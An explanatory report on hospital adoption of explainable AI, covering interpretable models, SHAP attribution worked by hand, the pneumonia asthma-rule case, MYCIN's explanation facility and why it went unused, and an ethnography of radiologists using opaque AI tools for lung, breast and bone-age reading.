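# Why Hospitals Do or Do Not Adopt Explainable AI

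## What explainable AI is and how hospitals decide to use a tool

Explainable AI (XAI) is artificial intelligence that gives people a usable account of why it produced a particular output. In a hospital, the output is usually a risk score, an alert or a reading of a scan. The account may be a list of the findings that raised a patient's score, or a coloured patch over the part of an X-ray that most influenced the reading. Most of this software is clinical decision support, which gives clinicians advice, alerts or scores about a specific patient. Hospitals have adopted clinical decision support both with and without explanations, and have left some of each kind unused.

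Brobbey, Bhosale and Ackom (2026), in *Beyond the black box in healthcare operations*, counted 187 peer-reviewed studies of explainable AI in health care from January 2015 to April 2026. Of these, 175 concerned diagnosis, particular diseases, imaging or general decision support, and only nine concerned hospital operations such as beds, staffing and patient flow. The search found only papers that used a term such as "explainable", so the count leaves out a good deal of scheduling software.

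Two unrelated kinds of opacity can prevent a hospital from seeing why a tool gave its output. Technical opacity means that the model is too complex for anyone to follow, including its maker. Proprietary opacity means that the owner does not disclose how the model works, so a ten-term formula is as opaque as a neural network if the vendor keeps the terms secret. XAI methods address technical opacity, while proprietary opacity ends only if a contract or law requires disclosure or the owner chooses to disclose.

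### Interpretable models, post hoc explanations and documentation

People use "explainable" for three different things, and a hospital that asks for one of them can easily receive another.

An interpretable model is simple enough in form that a person can read how each input changes the output. A points score on a laminated card is the homely example. A more powerful one is the generalized additive model, which computes the log odds of an outcome as a sum:

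$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots$$

Here *p* is the predicted probability, β₀ sets the average risk, and each *f* is a curve for one input that a doctor can look at on a graph. Logistic regression, which is widely used in medical statistics, is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) built an additive model of hospital readmission with 4,456 terms. That is too many graphs for anyone to read, but they could still sort the terms by how much each contributed to a single patient's risk. For one patient with a 93 percent predicted chance of returning within 30 days, the four largest contributions all came from counts of earlier hospital stays.

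A post hoc explanation comes from a separate method run after an opaque model has given its output. Feature attribution, the most common type, assigns each input a share of the output; SHAP and LIME are the best-known programs for it. Saliency maps shade the influential pixels in an image. Counterfactual methods look for the smallest change in the inputs that would have altered the result. Because all these methods are separate from the model, they can misdescribe it. Brobbey and colleagues report that most studies give accuracy figures but do little to test whether the explanations are faithful, stable or usable in a clinic.

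Model documentation covers the model as a whole, including its purpose, the patients in its training data, its accuracy and its known limits. It helps a hospital judge whether those patients resembled its own. The hospital can then check this through local validation, which tests the model on the hospital's own records. Documentation does not explain why a particular patient received a particular score, so a vendor's data sheet does not meet a request for explanations, though it may be more useful.

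### A Shapley value worked by hand

SHAP takes its name from the Shapley value, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley devised in the 1950s as a fair way to divide a payoff among cooperating players. In feature attribution the players are the inputs and the payoff is the model's output. For input *i* among a set *N* of *n* inputs, the share is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

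The term *v(S)* is the model's average output when it is given only the inputs in the set *S* and the missing ones are averaged over a reference group of patients. The bracket is the change in that average when input *i* is added to *S*. The fraction in front weights each *S* so that every order of adding the inputs counts equally.

Take an invented pneumonia score with two inputs, age and blood urea (a waste product that builds up when the kidneys struggle). With neither input known, the average predicted risk of death is 10 percent. With only this patient's age the prediction is 16, with only the urea 14, and with both 30. For two inputs each weight in the formula is one half, so:

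- age: ½ × (16 − 10) + ½ × (30 − 14) = 3 + 8 = 11
- urea: ½ × (14 − 10) + ½ × (30 − 16) = 2 + 7 = 9

The shares add up to 20, the difference between the average risk of 10 and the patient's risk of 30. This is the method's main appeal, because a clinician can see where the whole score came from.

The display in this example also leaves out how the inputs interact. Separately, age adds 6 points and urea adds 4. The remaining 10 appear only when the two occur together, and the method splits them equally, so a screen showing "age +11, urea +9" doesn't reveal that half of the increase came from the combination. The shares also depend on the reference group. If the same patient were compared with intensive care patients whose average predicted risk is 25 percent, the shares would have to add up to 5. Computing time is another limit. Because 46 inputs have about 70 trillion subsets, programs estimate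 the sum or use shortcuts for particular types of model. Finally, the shares describe how the model uses urea, which is a separate matter from whether urea affects the patient, as a project from the 1990s showed.

### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, researchers in Pittsburgh wanted to cut the cost of pneumonia care by finding patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. *The use of misclassification costs to learn rule based decision support models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) lists the candidate methods, including logistic regression, neural networks and systems of if-then rules. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) describes eight models trained on 9,847 patients from a database covering 78 US hospitals and tested on another 4,352.

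Caruana and colleagues report that, according to one rule from the project, pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. This is medically backwards, but the pattern was in the data because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that fewer of them died than average. A tool that used the pattern to decide who could go home would have denied asthmatic patients the intensive care that had lowered their death rate.

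The flaw affects more than one rule. In 1997, Cooper and colleagues had only inpatient records, so they had to assume, as they openly stated, that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. That assumption fails for asthma and for any other condition that hospitals treat early and aggressively.

The neural networks were the most accurate models, and the team considered them for a clinical trial but decided against it. The networks had trained on the same data, so they had presumably learned the asthma pattern too. The researchers knew ways to fix that, such as deleting the asthma input or retraining without asthmatic patients, but they worried about patterns they could not see. For example, pregnant women might also have received aggressive treatment and so looked safe. The team used logistic regression instead, which had the same asthma flaw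 but let a person find the weight responsible and change it.

The accuracy lost through that caution is usually measured as a difference in the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who had the bad outcome above one who did not; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The figures come from two datasets. Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005), in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, used 2,287 patients from five institutions and predicted death, severe complications or certain admissions to intensive care. In 2015 Caruana and colleagues returned to the larger database and predicted death.

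| Model | Readable by a person? | AUC, Cooper and colleagues 2005 | AUC, Caruana and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | No | 0.863 | about 0.02 above logistic regression in the 1990s study |
| Rule learner | Yes | 0.851 | – |
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.774 | 0.843 |
| Random forest | No | – | 0.846 |
| Boosted trees | No | – | 0.849 |
| Additive model | Yes | – | 0.854 |
| Additive model with pairs of inputs | Yes | – | 0.858 |

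The gap between 0.86 and 0.77 that Caruana and colleagues quote overstates the accuracy lost by using a readable model, which for pneumonia, at least, was almost none. In the 2005 study, logistic regression scored 0.828 with 1,200 training patients but 0.774 with 1,601, a drop the researchers thought might come from how they had selected variables. The rule learner, trained on the same 1,601 patients, came within about 0.01 of the neural network, a difference that was not statistically significant. On the larger database, the network's lead was small, and the newer additive models scored higher than both opaque methods in the same table.

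However, readable models did not guarantee that anyone would notice the problems. The 2015 additive model linked asthma to lower risk, as before, but it also linked chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain to lower risk, probably for the same reason. The 1990s team had missed both of these additional problems, even though its models were readable. The asthma graph also doesn't mention intensive care, so people who knew how hospitals treat asthmatics had to supply that explanation.

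Caruana and colleagues found a strangely shaped curve for heart rate and worked out that the database held no values between 40 and 120 because it stored normal rates as zero. Documentation would have explained the curve faster than any graph, since a note under a table in the 1997 paper states that the database recorded both normal and missing values as zero.

The story has become a standard argument for interpretable models, and a good one, but it comes from one of the participants some twenty years later. The wider group's views were mixed. In 2005 Cooper, Caruana and their co-authors urged researchers to seek the highest possible predictive performance, and estimated that following the neural network's advice could save the US about $1.5 billion a year. The estimate assumed that patients sent home would have fared the same there as they did in hospital.

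### Who decides in a hospital

Researchers planning a trial, not hospital executives, turned down the pneumonia network, and they could inspect how the alternatives worked. In a working hospital, the decision involves more people, few of whom ever see a model's weights.

Executives hold the budget and answer to the board. The IT department has to connect the tool to the electronic health record (EHR), the hospital's main software for patient data and orders, and keep it secure. Procurement staff negotiate the contract, including what the vendor must disclose. Legal and risk staff ask about privacy and about who pays when a patient is harmed, which US and European law treat differently. Medical and nursing leaders judge whether their colleagues can act on the output during a night shift. The EHR vendor and the regulator are outside the hospital but matter as much as anyone in it. The vendor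 can make its own model very easy to switch on and a rival's model slow to connect, and the regulator decides which products a company may sell as medical devices.

Brobbey and colleagues point out that a charge nurse, a bed manager, a quality lead and an executive may each need a different explanation of the same recommendation. A lawyer may care only that documentation exists.

Alami, Lehoux and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the integration of artificial intelligence in healthcare organisations and systems*, studied a large Canadian teaching hospital that was keen on AI. In 2021 it had 87 AI projects. Four had become part of its services, and about 82 were still in development, testing or early rollout. The researchers interviewed 29 people there, including senior managers, clinicians, procurement specialists, a lawyer, patients and vendors. The barriers in their summary are mostly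 mundane: disagreement about the tools' value, little evidence from real care, no money for installation, and no guidance on reimbursement or insurance. The summary does not list missing explanations as a barrier, but it does list trust between senior management and frontline teams among the things that helped. The study covers one enthusiastic hospital, and a count from 2021 is old by the standards of AI, but the gap between starting AI projects and making them part of services is not unique to this hospital.

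### Four steps of adoption

"The hospital adopted the tool" can mean that the hospital bought or built the tool, that it switched the tool on, that its clinicians use the output when they make decisions, or that it kept the tool after the launch funding ended and its first champion left. Implementation specialists make similar distinctions. *What is Implementation Science; and Why It Matters* (Fayaz-Bakhsh, Tania and colleagues, 2026) separates adoption, meaning first uptake, from penetration (integration within a service) and sustainability.

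Hospitals can adopt a technology and still rarely use it. *Beyond Adoption* (Greenhalgh, Wherton and colleagues, 2017) cites a national audit of remote consultations in Norway. Three quarters of hospitals had adopted them in principle, yet in 2013 they made up fewer than 1 percent of outpatient consultations in the participating specialties. A survey of whether hospitals had the technology would therefore have made its adoption look successful.

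Even after a hospital switches a tool on, alert fatigue can keep clinicians from using it. They ignore alerts because too many are false or unhelpful. When a condition is rare, most alerts can be false. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 patients have the condition, and that a tool catches 80 percent of them while wrongly flagging 10 percent of everyone else. It raises 16 true alerts and 98 false ones, so a nurse who answers every alert finds a sick patient about one time in seven. Adding an explanation to each alert does not change that ratio. Explanations might help the nurse dismiss false alerts faster, or they might only give her more to read. Experiments are needed to find out whether they improve decisions.

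### Two ways to analyse the decision

*The iron cage revisited* (DiMaggio and Powell, 1983) describes three pressures that make organizations in the same field resemble each other. Coercive pressure comes from law, government and others on whom an organization depends, which for a hospital can include its EHR vendor. Normative pressure comes from the professions, whose members train alike and carry shared standards from one employer to the next. Mimetic pressure leads organizations to imitate each other, because copying a respected neighbour is a safe choice when nobody can tell what works. On this view, a hospital might install a sepsis alert, or insist on explanations, because its peers have done so, with no evidence that either helps patients. But this kind of imitation is hard to tell apart from sensible learning, since a hospital that copies a neighbour whose tool saves lives is also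 imitating. The theory also explains less well why two similar hospitals might buy the same product and only one switch it off.

Greenhalgh and colleagues built the NASSS framework around the ways technology programmes fail. Its name stands for nonadoption, abandonment, scale-up, spread and sustainability. The researchers reviewed 28 earlier frameworks and followed six technology programmes in British health and social care, including video consultations and pendant alarms, for up to three years. The framework has seven domains: the illness, the technology, the value proposition (who gains, and whether it is worth the money), the people who must adopt it, the organization, the wider context of law and policy, and the way all of these change one another over time. Each can be simple, complicated or complex, and programmes that were complex in several domains rarely if ever became routine.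 Explanation belongs mainly to one of the framework's 13 questions, which asks whether people accept and trust the information a technology produces and find it sufficient for a decision. This suggests that an explanation alone will not bring a tool into practice. Greenhalgh and colleagues meant the framework to prompt discussion rather than to serve as a checklist, and it is loose as a result. When Alami and colleagues applied it to AI in the Canadian hospital, every theme from their interviews fitted into the existing domains, which suggests that the framework has good coverage but also that it rules very little out.

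## MYCIN, the 1970s program that explained its advice and never entered routine care

A group at Stanford University began building MYCIN some twenty years before the pneumonia researchers turned down their neural network. The program advised doctors on antibiotics for serious infections. People could read it, and a doctor could ask it to justify its questions and conclusions. It later matched specialists in a blinded test but never entered routine care.

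Work on MYCIN began in 1972. Most of what is known about the project comes from the people who ran it, mainly from *Rule-Based Expert Systems* (Buchanan and Shortliffe, 1984), a collection of the group's papers with unusually frank commentary on what went wrong.

### How MYCIN chose an antibiotic

Doctors treating a severe infection often have to pick drugs before the laboratory has identified the organism, which can take a day or two. MYCIN worked out which organisms were likely enough or dangerous enough to treat, and then chose drugs to cover them. Its medical knowledge consisted mainly of if-then rules drawn from infectious disease specialists, about 200 of them in 1975 and almost 500 by 1978. Shortliffe, in *Details of the Consultation System*, works through a rule with three conditions:

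- the organism is gram-negative (a result from a standard staining test), and
- it is rod-shaped, and
- it is aerobic, meaning that it grows in air.

If all three hold, there is "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, the family that includes *E. coli*.

The 0.8 is a certainty factor, a number between −1 (certainly false) and 1 (certainly true). The specialist who supplied a rule used it to express how strongly the conditions support the conclusion. Facts about the patient carried certainty factors too. Suppose the stain is beyond doubt (1.0), the rod shape is fairly clear (0.8) and the aerobic growth is less so (0.6). MYCIN took the lowest of the three and multiplied it by the rule's own factor:

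$$0.8 \times \min(1.0,\ 0.8,\ 0.6) = 0.48$$

If a second rule then gave the same conclusion support of 0.3, the program added 0.3 of the remaining distance to 1, for a total of 0.48 + 0.3 × 0.52, or about 0.64. It treated support of 0.2 or less as no support, so if two rules each gave streptococcus 0.1, the combined support of 0.19 left it off the list. The cutoff also meant the doctor had fewer questions to answer, because the program dropped a rule as soon as one condition failed and did not ask about the rest.

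Certainty factors look like probabilities but do not behave like them. *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (1985) shows that their original definition was inconsistent with the way MYCIN combined them. The developers had already conceded in *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of their book, that their attempt to justify the numbers from probability theory was flawed. They also reported that the advice barely depended on the exact values, so a specialist need not worry whether a rule deserved 0.7 or 0.8.

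The program decided which rules to try by backward chaining. It began with a goal, such as identifying the organisms that needed treatment, and looked up the rules whose conclusions were relevant to it. If a condition in one of those rules was unknown, determining it became the next goal, and so on. MYCIN prompted the doctor for information when its rules could not supply the answer.

### The WHY and HOW commands

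MYCIN could always display the reason for a question because every question served some goal. Van Melle's *The Structure of the MYCIN System* reproduces a session in which the program prompts a doctor to enter whether penicillinase, an enzyme that destroys penicillin, had been added to a blood culture. The doctor types WHY instead of answering. MYCIN then displays the reason, which is that the answer will help to show whether the organism is a contaminant (a stray microbe that got into the sample). It also lists the facts already established, that the culture came from blood and the organism is gram-positive, and prints the rule it is trying to apply, which has a certainty factor of 0.4.

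A second WHY brings up the next higher goal, with the explanation that a contaminant would not be causing serious disease. A third brings up the goal above that, deciding which organisms require treatment. The HOW command works down through the reasoning instead. When the doctor asks how MYCIN knew the organism's identity, the program responds that the doctor had been unsure when asked, so it used another rule and concluded group A streptococcus with a certainty of only 0.29. After a consultation, the doctor could also ask in simple English why the program had rejected an organism, and it would show which condition had failed.

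MYCIN was an interpretable model, and these answers came straight from the rules it had used, so they could not misdescribe the calculation as a post hoc explanation can. However, the developers admit in *Major Lessons from This Work* that users could not get the medical theory behind a rule, and that the rules mixed causes, definitions and statistical associations without marking which was which. For example, "Streptomycin can cause deafness" and "meningitis outbreaks go with crowded housing" had the same form. Doctors who already knew the medicine could fill in what was missing, but students found the rules hard to learn from.

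Backward chaining also made consultations slow and irritating. The program controlled the conversation, so a doctor who knew the decisive fact at the outset had to wait until MYCIN asked for it. This design made WHY easy to answer, but the developers had chosen it largely to avoid having to make a computer understand free text.

### The blinded evaluation

*Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) tested MYCIN's advice on meningitis. A physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods picked ten difficult cases from the records of a county hospital affiliated with Stanford. The cases had to include tuberculous, fungal, viral and bacterial meningitis, with no more than three viral cases. Five Stanford infectious disease specialists, a senior fellow, a resident, a medical student and MYCIN each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. The human prescribers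 had no time limit and could use any reference book. The treatments the patients had actually received made a tenth set of prescriptions.

Eight meningitis experts from other institutions then rated all 100 prescriptions, in random order and in a standard format. They did not know that one prescriber was a computer. A prescription counted as acceptable if the expert judged it equivalent to his own choice or a reasonable alternative to it.

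| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable", out of 80 | Cases accepted by a majority of experts, out of 10 | Cases in which the drugs missed a treatable infection |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Five Stanford specialists, average | 44.4 (55.5%) | 4.4 | 2 in total among the five |
| Infectious disease fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Doctors who treated the patients | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
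| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN's 65 percent was the highest score, but the best Stanford specialist had 62.5 percent, a difference of two ratings out of 80. The significance test that Yu and colleagues report rejects the hypothesis that all ten prescribers were equally good, which is unsurprising because a student scored 30 percent. The scores suggest that MYCIN prescribed about as well as the specialists. Its score looks low mostly because experts disagree so much. In one of the three cases where it did not get a majority, four of the eight evaluators had prescribed exactly what it did.

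Popular accounts of the study sometimes misstate the score as 69 percent, and even the developers' own closing chapter calls the cases "randomly selected", although the physician had chosen them for difficulty and variety. Yu and colleagues defend that choice, arguing that random cases might have been too routine to challenge either the program or the doctors. The sample was also small, at ten cases. The test did not reproduce conditions on a ward, since the evaluators saw the prescriptions without the explanations and nobody had to use a terminal while a sick patient waited.

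### What physicians wanted from computer advice

The group had assumed from the start that doctors would not take advice from a program that could not explain itself. It had no data on this until 1980, when it surveyed physicians in connection with a Stanford tutorial on AI in medicine. *An analysis of physician attitudes regarding computer-based clinical consultation systems* (Teach and Shortliffe, 1981) reports answers from 146 physicians, of whom 85 had signed up for the tutorial and 61 were Stanford faculty or affiliated doctors who had not. They rated the importance of 15 possible demands on such systems from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important).

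| Rank | A consultation system should... | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | explain its diagnostic and treatment decisions | 1.42 |
| 2 | be available at any time and place | 1.14 |
| 3 | show an understanding of its own medical knowledge | 0.99 |
| 9 | demand little effort to learn or use | 0.35 |
| 10 | respond to voice and not require typing | 0.26 |
| 13 | never make an error in treatment planning | −0.25 |
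| 14 | never make an incorrect diagnosis | −0.45 |
| 15 | become the standard for acceptable practice | −0.80 |

Doctors surveyed by Teach and Shortliffe ranked a program's ability to explain its advice first and freedom from error almost last. Teach and Shortliffe conclude that doctors will accept a program that errs about as often as a human expert if it can justify its advice, but will reject one that gives advice dogmatically, however accurate it is.

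The survey can't support a claim that strong. Most of the respondents had enrolled in a course on the subject, and only 41 percent of the others who received the questionnaire returned it. The researchers caution in a footnote that they cannot generalize with certainty to the country's physicians, but write a page later that a national survey would probably give much the same results. A larger problem is that respondents were rating hypothetical systems. MYCIN could explain its advice, the feature they ranked first, yet its developers had already shelved the program for reasons much closer to ease of use and freedom from typing, which respondents ranked ninth and tenth.

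### Why the developers gave up

MYCIN never reached the first step of adoption, in which a hospital obtains a tool. Its developers had intended from the outset to test it on the wards but never did, so clinicians never turned it down. The developers predicted that clinicians would reject it, and by late 1978 the group was keeping the program only for demonstrations and student projects.

The chapter *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* gives the developers' fullest account of why MYCIN never entered routine care. A doctor who wanted advice would have had to find a free terminal, log on and type answers to 50 or 60 questions. Many of the answers were laboratory results that other computers at Stanford already held. When the shared research machine was busy, a consultation could take 30 minutes or even an hour. The group thought about connecting MYCIN to the laboratory computers but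 did not have the resources, and a research machine could not have given doctors a dependable service anyway. The developers write in the closing chapter that most clinicians would rather telephone a specialist.

The developers also had the impression that most physicians were content with their own antibiotic choices and felt no need for help, though the survey did not cover this. The researchers had found good evidence that physicians often choose antibiotics badly. The developers came to think that they had designed the program largely for doctors outside universities, whom they rarely met.

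Hardware was another obstacle. MYCIN was written in Interlisp, a programming language that ran on computers found in computer science laboratories but not in wards or doctors' offices. Moving it to smaller computers would have meant rewriting a large, complicated program, which nobody in the group wanted to do.

The project was also losing staff and money. Two of its infectious disease specialists, Stanton Axline and Victor Yu, were leaving Stanford. After three years of support from the US National Institutes of Health, the project found funding only for its computer science work. The researchers also admit they lacked enthusiasm, since they had found flaws in MYCIN's design and preferred to start again. Within five years, a new generation of antibiotics had made MYCIN's rules badly out of date.

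Some accounts add that no hospital department owned MYCIN. The developers do not name this as a barrier in either of the two chapters where they explain why the system went unused, but it is a reasonable inference from what they describe. MYCIN ran on a research group's computer and was funded by research grants. When the grants ended and the specialists left, apparently nobody at the hospital was responsible for keeping its rules current.

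The group applied these lessons to its next program, ONCOCIN, which advised on chemotherapy for patients in experimental treatment plans. Doctors in Stanford's oncology clinic began using it in May 1981. They spent five to seven minutes entering data on a screen laid out like the paper form they would otherwise have filled in. A panel on the same screen showed a short justification for whichever drug dose the cursor was on, so doctors could get an explanation without typing a command.

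After doctors objected to being interrupted with extra questions, the team moved those questions to a later part of the form. It also stopped asking doctors to justify small dose changes when they objected to that. By the team's account, a small printer made ONCOCIN more attractive immediately by producing the note for the patient's chart, which saved the doctor from dictating it. A full-time data manager trained users and kept the records up to date. In 1984, ONCOCIN still covered a limited number of patients and treatment plans, and it differed from MYCIN in too many ways to attribute its use to any one difference.

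### Was it liability?

MYCIN's developers did not include liability in their list of what stopped them. A common retelling nevertheless holds that MYCIN worked but that fear of lawsuits kept it out of hospitals, because nobody could say who would be responsible if the computer was wrong. Yu and colleagues did list "legal implications" among the matters still to be settled, along with cost, acceptability and the effect on patients. In the closing chapter, the developers also note that a doctor who prescribes without understanding the alternatives may be legally negligent, but they give this as a reason why a program must explain itself, which MYCIN could do.

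The survey provides little support for the claim. On average, the physicians thought it slightly unlikely that consultation systems would cause serious legal and ethical problems such as malpractice suits (0.32 on a scale where +2 meant very unlikely). Opinions varied widely, so a fair number were worried. The physicians thought it more likely that such systems would increase government control of medicine, that patients would blame the computer for mistakes, and that care would cost more.

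ONCOCIN is the best evidence that liability alone did not keep MYCIN out of routine care. Less than three years after MYCIN was shelved, doctors at the same university were using the same research group's ONCOCIN, which recommended doses of toxic cancer drugs. If liability had been enough to keep computer advice out of the clinic, it should have kept out ONCOCIN too. ONCOCIN did have some protection, because its advice followed written treatment plans and the team told doctors in training that the final decision was theirs. A MYCIN sold to hospitals across the country, prescribing for patients its makers would never see, might well have run into legal trouble, but the project ended long before hospitals had to consider that risk.

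## Three radiology departments in one US hospital

Forty years after MYCIN's developers shelved it, three radiology departments at a large US teaching hospital each had an AI tool that, unlike MYCIN, gave no reasons for its results. One department came to depend on its tool, and the other two mostly ignored theirs.

*To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022) gives the hospital the pseudonym Urbanside. The fieldwork there began in January 2019 and lasted ten months. The researchers observed 40 radiologists in chest, breast and pediatric imaging for more than 500 hours and took notes on more than 1,000 diagnoses. They also held 33 interviews, 12 formal and the rest short conversations during the working day. Because the radiologists were training students and junior doctors, they often reasoned aloud, which helped the researchers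 record how they reached a diagnosis.

The findings concern tools from 2019. According to *Closing the Trust Gap in Medical Imaging AI*, the US Food and Drug Administration cleared 78 percent of its authorized AI-enabled devices after that year. All three Urbanside tools used neural networks and had good published results. The radiologists read each case themselves before looking at the tool's result and remained responsible for the reports they signed. Radiologists in all three departments looked at the results but differed in what they did next.

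| | Lung cancer | Breast cancer | Bone age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | CT scan in thin slices, often with earlier scans | Eight mammogram views, often with earlier ones | One X-ray of the hand |
| Workload | No figure given | Over 100 patients a day, under 3 minutes each | 7 or 8 a day, among 40 to 50 other cases |
| Tool's output | Circles around suspected nodules | Shapes on suspicious spots | An age in years and months, with "normal" or "abnormal" |
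| Published accuracy | Similar to radiologists | Similar to radiologists | Over 95% agreement with radiologists on normal or abnormal |
| Disagreed with the radiologist | In most cases | In a large majority of cases | In about two thirds of cases |

### Lung nodules

The chest radiologists looked for nodules, small spots in the lung that may be early cancer or harmless. A CT scan can contain hundreds of little white circles that are only blood vessels or bone. Radiologists tell nodules apart from these by scrolling through the slices, because a vessel continues from one slice to the next while a nodule stops abruptly. Changing the contrast or checking an older scan also helps. One radiologist stopped worrying about a three-millimetre nodule when she saw that it had been the same size five years earlier.

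The department had bought its tool several years before as an add-on to its CT system. The tool sometimes missed a nodule that the radiologist had found, but more often it circled places the radiologist had passed over, and nobody could see why in either case. One radiologist asked how it could tell which spots were nodules.

When the tool circled a spot they had not expected, the radiologists went back to the scan. They zoomed in on the circle, scrolled through the slices around it, changed the contrast and pulled up earlier scans, much as they did with any doubtful spot. One radiologist with three unexpected circles rejected one and added the other two to his findings. Another quickly saw that his two marked normal bone. Even those who overruled the tool ended up more confident in their diagnosis.

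Lebovitz and colleagues call this "AI interrogation", meaning the work a person does to relate an AI result to their own judgement and reconcile the two. The name is slightly misleading because the tool could not answer questions, and the radiologists were examining the scan instead.

When the tool's results failed to load one afternoon, a radiologist messaged and then phoned the technician, and read another patient's scan while she waited. After learning that the system was down, she reread the first scan several times and reluctantly wrote her report without the tool.

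### Mammograms

Reading 100 mammograms at just under three minutes each takes almost five hours. *Diagnostic Doubt and Artificial Intelligence* (Lebovitz, 2019), an earlier conference paper from the same fieldwork, reports that the head of the breast section called the task "the gulag".

The radiologists had to find abnormal spots and then judge whether each was likely to be cancer. They found both tasks hard, especially the second. A spot's shape and edges could suggest one answer and the patient's family history another, and colleagues often disagreed. The tool's only output was a star on a suspected mass, a triangle on suspected calcifications (flecks of calcium that can be an early sign of cancer) and a plus sign where it detected both.

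The department had such a tool partly because of insurance. Lebovitz and colleagues report that in 2003, after research on these tools, the US government required insurers to pay for their use in breast screening, and imaging centres across the country bought them. Urbanside got its tool as an add-on from its mammography vendor.

When the tool marked a spot that radiologists had thought normal, they usually glanced at it and dismissed it as a false alarm. One complained that the marked calcifications looked identical to others the tool had not marked. When the tool did not mark a spot that worried them, they ignored that too, and one explained that nobody would cancel a biopsy because of a missing mark. So neither kind of disagreement was likely to change a diagnosis. Some radiologists conceded that the tool could detect tiny calcifications in very dense breasts better than they could.

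It is unclear whether this left patients worse off. In one case, a radiologist called a patient back about a spot the tool had not marked, and a colleague judged the spot benign after taking new images. The patient might have avoided the second visit if the first radiologist had given weight to the missing mark. But Lebovitz and colleagues had no long-term outcomes to show who was right in this case or the others.

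### Bone age

Doctors deciding whether a slow-growing child needs hormone treatment want to know how mature the child's skeleton is. At Urbanside, radiologists judged this by comparing an X-ray of the child's hand with an atlas that has one standard picture for each year of age. They considered this easy work and ideal for a computer. In 2018, as part of a study across several hospitals, they installed a tool from a research institution that filled in its estimate on the report form before they opened the case.

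According to Lebovitz, the radiologists corrected the tool's bone age estimate in over 68 percent of cases, by anything from one month to two and a half years. This is compatible with the published 95 percent figure, which measured only whether the tool and radiologists agreed that a bone age was normal for the child. The normal range is wide enough that in one case the tool's 17 years 4 months and the radiologist's 19 years both counted as normal. Many of the disagreements probably made no difference to the child.

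The radiologists wanted to resolve their disagreements with the tool. One had estimated a bone age of eight or nine years and tried to find out why the tool's estimate was close to ten. But she could only look again at the same X-ray and atlas, and she kept her original answer. The tool's precision also puzzled the radiologists, because it could give an age such as 11 years 8 months, for which the atlas has no picture.

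Two radiologists wondered which bones the tool relied on, because they themselves gave more weight to the fingers than to the wrist. A saliency map might have shown them. Lebovitz and colleagues learned from published papers that the tool's algorithm could produce such maps, but Urbanside had not installed that feature, and the researchers do not report why. Other questions needed documentation to answer. One radiologist told Lebovitz she would trust the tool more if she knew experienced pediatric radiologists had read all the training images.

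The tool did influence how some of the radiologists reported bone age. One reported an age of 13 years 4 months and, when Lebovitz asked how she had arrived at it, said she had probably started using months because the AI did.

### Why the lung department was different

All three tools were about equally opaque in the technical sense. Lebovitz and colleagues argue that opacity also depends on whether a radiologist's work lets her settle a disagreement with the tool without knowing its reasons. The lung radiologists could do this by examining a detailed scan in many ways.

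The researchers suggest that radiologists are more likely to do this kind of checking when they believe the tool can reduce their uncertainty, have enough time, and have images rich enough to provide new evidence. The lung radiologists believed the tool detected things they missed, and they had rich images, so they found the time. The breast radiologists had little time and had concluded after years of false alarms that the tool added nothing. The bone age radiologists had only one X-ray to check and already considered themselves good at the task. Lebovitz and colleagues offer these factors as ideas for further research, and evidence from three departments can't support much more than that.

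A leader of AI research at Urbanside told the researchers that a tool needs no explanation if users can see that it performs well. They consider this view out of touch with practice. The lung department fits it better than the other two, since its radiologists embraced an unexplained tool. But they did so by checking its individual marks, because published accuracy figures were not enough.

The contrast is less clear in the earlier paper, from 2019. By then Lebovitz had observed 34 radiologists and just over 500 diagnoses. She described the chest and breast departments together and wrote that the tools' marks rarely led to meaningful changes in a diagnosis. Both papers quote a chest radiologist saying, in almost identical words, that the tool occasionally finds something she "just couldn't see", but only the earlier one includes her preceding comment that she takes the tool "with a grain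 of salt" because it marks so much that is normal.

The 2022 paper covers about twice as many diagnoses, so it deserves more weight. But neither paper gives a count of how often the lung radiologists changed their minds, so the reported difference between the departments depends on how the researchers interpreted their notes.

### Accuracy, type of error and workload

The breast radiologists had a simpler explanation, that their tool was bad. They told Lebovitz that it marked things they had already seen and almost never anything they had missed. They may have been right. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023) reviews research on older detection software of this kind. In one study, radiologists using it were more likely to miss cancers that the software missed. In another, it helped them find easy cancers but made them worse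 at finding difficult ones.

The published results for Urbanside's breast tool were about as good as those for its lung tool, but Lebovitz and colleagues did not test any of the tools on the hospital's own patients. A chest radiologist said the lung tool was often wrong, so a tool could make many mistakes and still be used regularly. Accuracy is even harder to assess for bone age, because the usual standard is radiologists' opinion.

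The type of error that a tool can correct probably matters more. A radiologist can overlook a lung nodule, but if a tool circles the spot, she can often see for herself whether a nodule is there. *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists' Trust* (Ewals, Heesterbeek et al., 2024) cites a study of lung cancers that radiologists had missed on screening scans. Of these cancers, 35 percent were not visible on the scan, 50 percent were visible but overlooked, and 15 percent were noticed but not diagnosed as cancer. So about three quarters of the visible cancers (50 of the 65 percent) were overlooked, which is the kind of error a circle can correct.

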